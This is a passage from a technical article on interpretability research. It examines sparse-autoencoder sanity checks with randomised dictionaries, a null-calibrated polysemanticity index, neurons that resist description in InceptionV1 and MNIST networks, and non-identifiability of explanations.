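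### Randomising the dictionary instead

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised part of the autoencoder. One baseline fixed the decoder directions at random values, and another did the same for the encoder directions. A third let the decoder directions move during training but kept their cosine similarity with their random starting points at 0.8 or more. The main tests used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

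| Measure | Partly random dictionary | Fully trained dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Recognising known concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted changes to the model's output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These baselines are only partly random. If the written directions are fixed, training can still determine when each feature fires. The third baseline constrains training even less. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 allows a lot of learning. The table shows that full training adds little to the usual scores, but not that the trained features are meaningless.

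Korznikov and colleagues' experiment with artificial data is harder to explain away, because they knew the true features. They made activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder a dictionary of exactly 3,200 entries. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. The recovered features were mostly the most common ones. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well even when most of its dictionary entries don't match the true features.

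### An index of polysemanticity

Null models can also test the claim that a neuron has several meanings, since a clustering method will return clusters for almost any neuron. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, by Gupta and Kumar, builds a null into each of the three checks mentioned earlier. For each channel in the last two stages of a ResNet-50, they take the 50 image patches that activate it most, represent them with CLIP, and sort them into two to five clusters. They then compare the score on each check with 20 randomised versions:

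- For the separation of the clusters (S), the null applies random rotations to the CLIP vectors.
- For their match with the class labels (Q), the null shuffles the cluster assignments.
- For how clearly one text description fits each cluster better than the next best (D), the null uses unrelated or shuffled descriptions.

If a score is z standard deviations above the mean of its null distribution, its calibrated value is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is 0.5 at chance level and approaches 1 as z increases. The index is the product of the three calibrated values, so a channel at chance level on all three scores gets 0.5³ = 0.125.

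The index separated real channels from the null with an AUROC of 0.987 in the last stage and 0.940 in the stage before it. But the null for S has a problem. Rotation leaves every distance between vectors unchanged, and the separation of clusters depends only on those distances. If a channel has an S of 0.3, all its rotated versions should also have 0.3, so its calibrated value should be 0.5 however clear the clusters are. Yet the paper reports a perfect AUROC of 1.000 for S alone in the last stage. Small variations between clustering runs could play some part, but the null as described can't show whether a channel's clusters are real. The scores for Q and D alone, 0.934 and 0.874, don't have this problem.

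Even with a sound null, shuffling the clusters can show only that a channel's top patches group by class more than expected by chance. It can't show that the groups are unrelated, so a channel for several breeds of dog might pass the test. The index is also higher in the last stage, which Gupta and Kumar take as a sign that polysemanticity grows with depth. But later channels respond to whole objects and large parts, which class labels and captions describe better than they describe textures, and this alone could raise the index. The ranking of channels also isn't very stable, since using 40 patches instead of 50 gave a rank correlation of only about 0.4 with the original ranking.

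To test whether the clusters matter to the network, Gupta and Kumar chose ten channels with a high index, replaced the most activating patch in an image, and measured the change in the channel's activation. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by an average of 0.15, relative to the channel's usual range. Patches from the channel's other cluster, or from an unrelated channel, lowered it.

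The channel therefore responds differently to the two clusters, at least within the surrounding image. But the result is odd evidence for two separate meanings, because patches from the other cluster are also among the 50 that activate the channel most, so they should work about as well. Perhaps they depend on surroundings that the new image lacks.

### Neurons that nobody could describe

All these tests need a claim to work on. For some neurons, experienced researchers never got that far.

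In 2020, Olah and colleagues sorted the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers of InceptionV1 into families. The last of these layers, mixed3b, which contains the curve detectors, was the most difficult. They reported that many of its neurons have no simple description in terms of edges, colours or textures, but aren't specific to any object either. Some seem to be early steps towards detecting an animal's body part, but also respond to many other things.

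Researchers investigated some of these unclassified neurons at length but spent only a few minutes on many others. Gorton's sparse autoencoders have since helped interpret some neurons in the same layers, including neuron 44 in conv2d1, which had also gone unclassified. In mixed3b, though, the neurons that Gorton split already had rough labels. So there is some reason to think that units other than neurons would make more of the layer intelligible, but her results don't show how much more.

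In the January 2024 edition of *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic described their failed attempt to explain much smaller networks, which recognise the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. Such a network is easy to understand without a hidden layer, because each pixel counts for or against each digit. Adding one hidden layer produced neurons they could not interpret. They knew of no explanation of how even these networks work, though they had expected them to be easier to understand than language models.

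Sparse dictionaries trained on networks with one to three layers of 16 to 64 neurons learned many features that looked like templates for one way of drawing a digit. A feature for one kind of 0 raised the network's score for 0. No features were found for parts of digits, such as loops or lines.

The team wasn't sure that the network uses these templates, because the features could just be clusters of similar images. Reconstructing the activations well took either about as many features as there were images or many active features per image. A dictionary with one feature per image can reconstruct any set of activations, whatever the network does. The team also hoped to find an "elbow", a dictionary size beyond which extra features stop helping much, but didn't.

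They considered the effect on the output their best evidence, but clusters of images could also produce that effect. The network classifies most zeros correctly, so the average activation over almost any group of zeros tends to favour the answer 0.

Jermyn and colleagues offered two possible reasons for the failure. Superposition may hide the features, and templates would be well suited to superposition because only one digit is present at a time. Alternatively, small networks may be odd and have no "crisp abstractions" to find. Foote's later experiment on a digit network doesn't show which explanation is right, because it tested a new penalty for autoencoders rather than an account of how the network tells digits apart.

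### A missing description, or none to find

Past cases give some support to the view that researchers have not yet found the right description. High-low frequency detectors and the neurons that add modulo 113 both looked disordered until someone thought of the right property or the right order.

In the same edition of *Circuits Updates*, Chen and Olah describe a neuron that the usual methods would probably misjudge. They trained a one-layer language model so that few neurons were active at a time, and cut off the other routes to its output. One neuron fired weakly on personal pronouns and strongly on the "m" in "diplomacy". No other active neuron distinguished the two cases, yet the model predicted words like "was" after the weak activation and "acy" after the strong one.

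Chen and Olah show how a single activation x can stand for three things, A, B and C, if the output layer gives them the scores x, 3x − 3 and 5x − 8:

| Activation x | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −3 | A |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | B |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 | C |

Such a neuron follows an exact rule, but no single direction represents A, B or C. A sparse autoencoder would be the wrong tool here because the method assumes that a feature's direction determines its meaning and its strength indicates only how much of it is present. The model was artificial, and Chen and Olah don't claim that ordinary models often work this way.

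A unit could also be orderly without having a short description in words. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* adapts the usual scoring methods so that nobody has to write an explanation. By this standard, a feature is interpretable if people can tell text that activates it from text that doesn't. If people could correctly sort new inputs by whether they activate one of the mixed3b neurons, that neuron would have a pattern that nobody has named yet.

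The opposite view is that some neurons have no accurate description much shorter than the full list of their weights. For a first-layer neuron in an MNIST network, that list has 784 input weights, one per pixel. Training rewards correct answers and doesn't require each neuron to compute something that a person could summarise.

There may also be no fact about which of several descriptions is right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this *non-identifiability* and distinguishes two sources. Several explanations may fit the same measurements equally well, or a network may contain several pathways that are each enough to produce the behaviour. The paper cites exhaustive searches of small networks that found many incompatible explanations for one behaviour. More interventions can help with redundant pathways, and stricter limits on what counts as an explanation can help when too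 many fit, but neither is certain to leave exactly one explanation.

Failure to find a description is weak evidence that none exists, especially after only a few minutes' work. It would be better to measure how much more accurate a description becomes as it gets longer. If a short description captures most of a unit's behaviour and further detail adds little, there is probably a real pattern. If accuracy keeps rising steadily until the description is as long as the weights, there may be nothing to summarise. The MNIST experiments found no clear point where the gains levelled off, which is mild evidence for the second case. But they tested only descriptions made of sparse directions, and a neuron like the one for pronouns and "diplomacy" could fail that test even if a one-line rule describes its behaviour.
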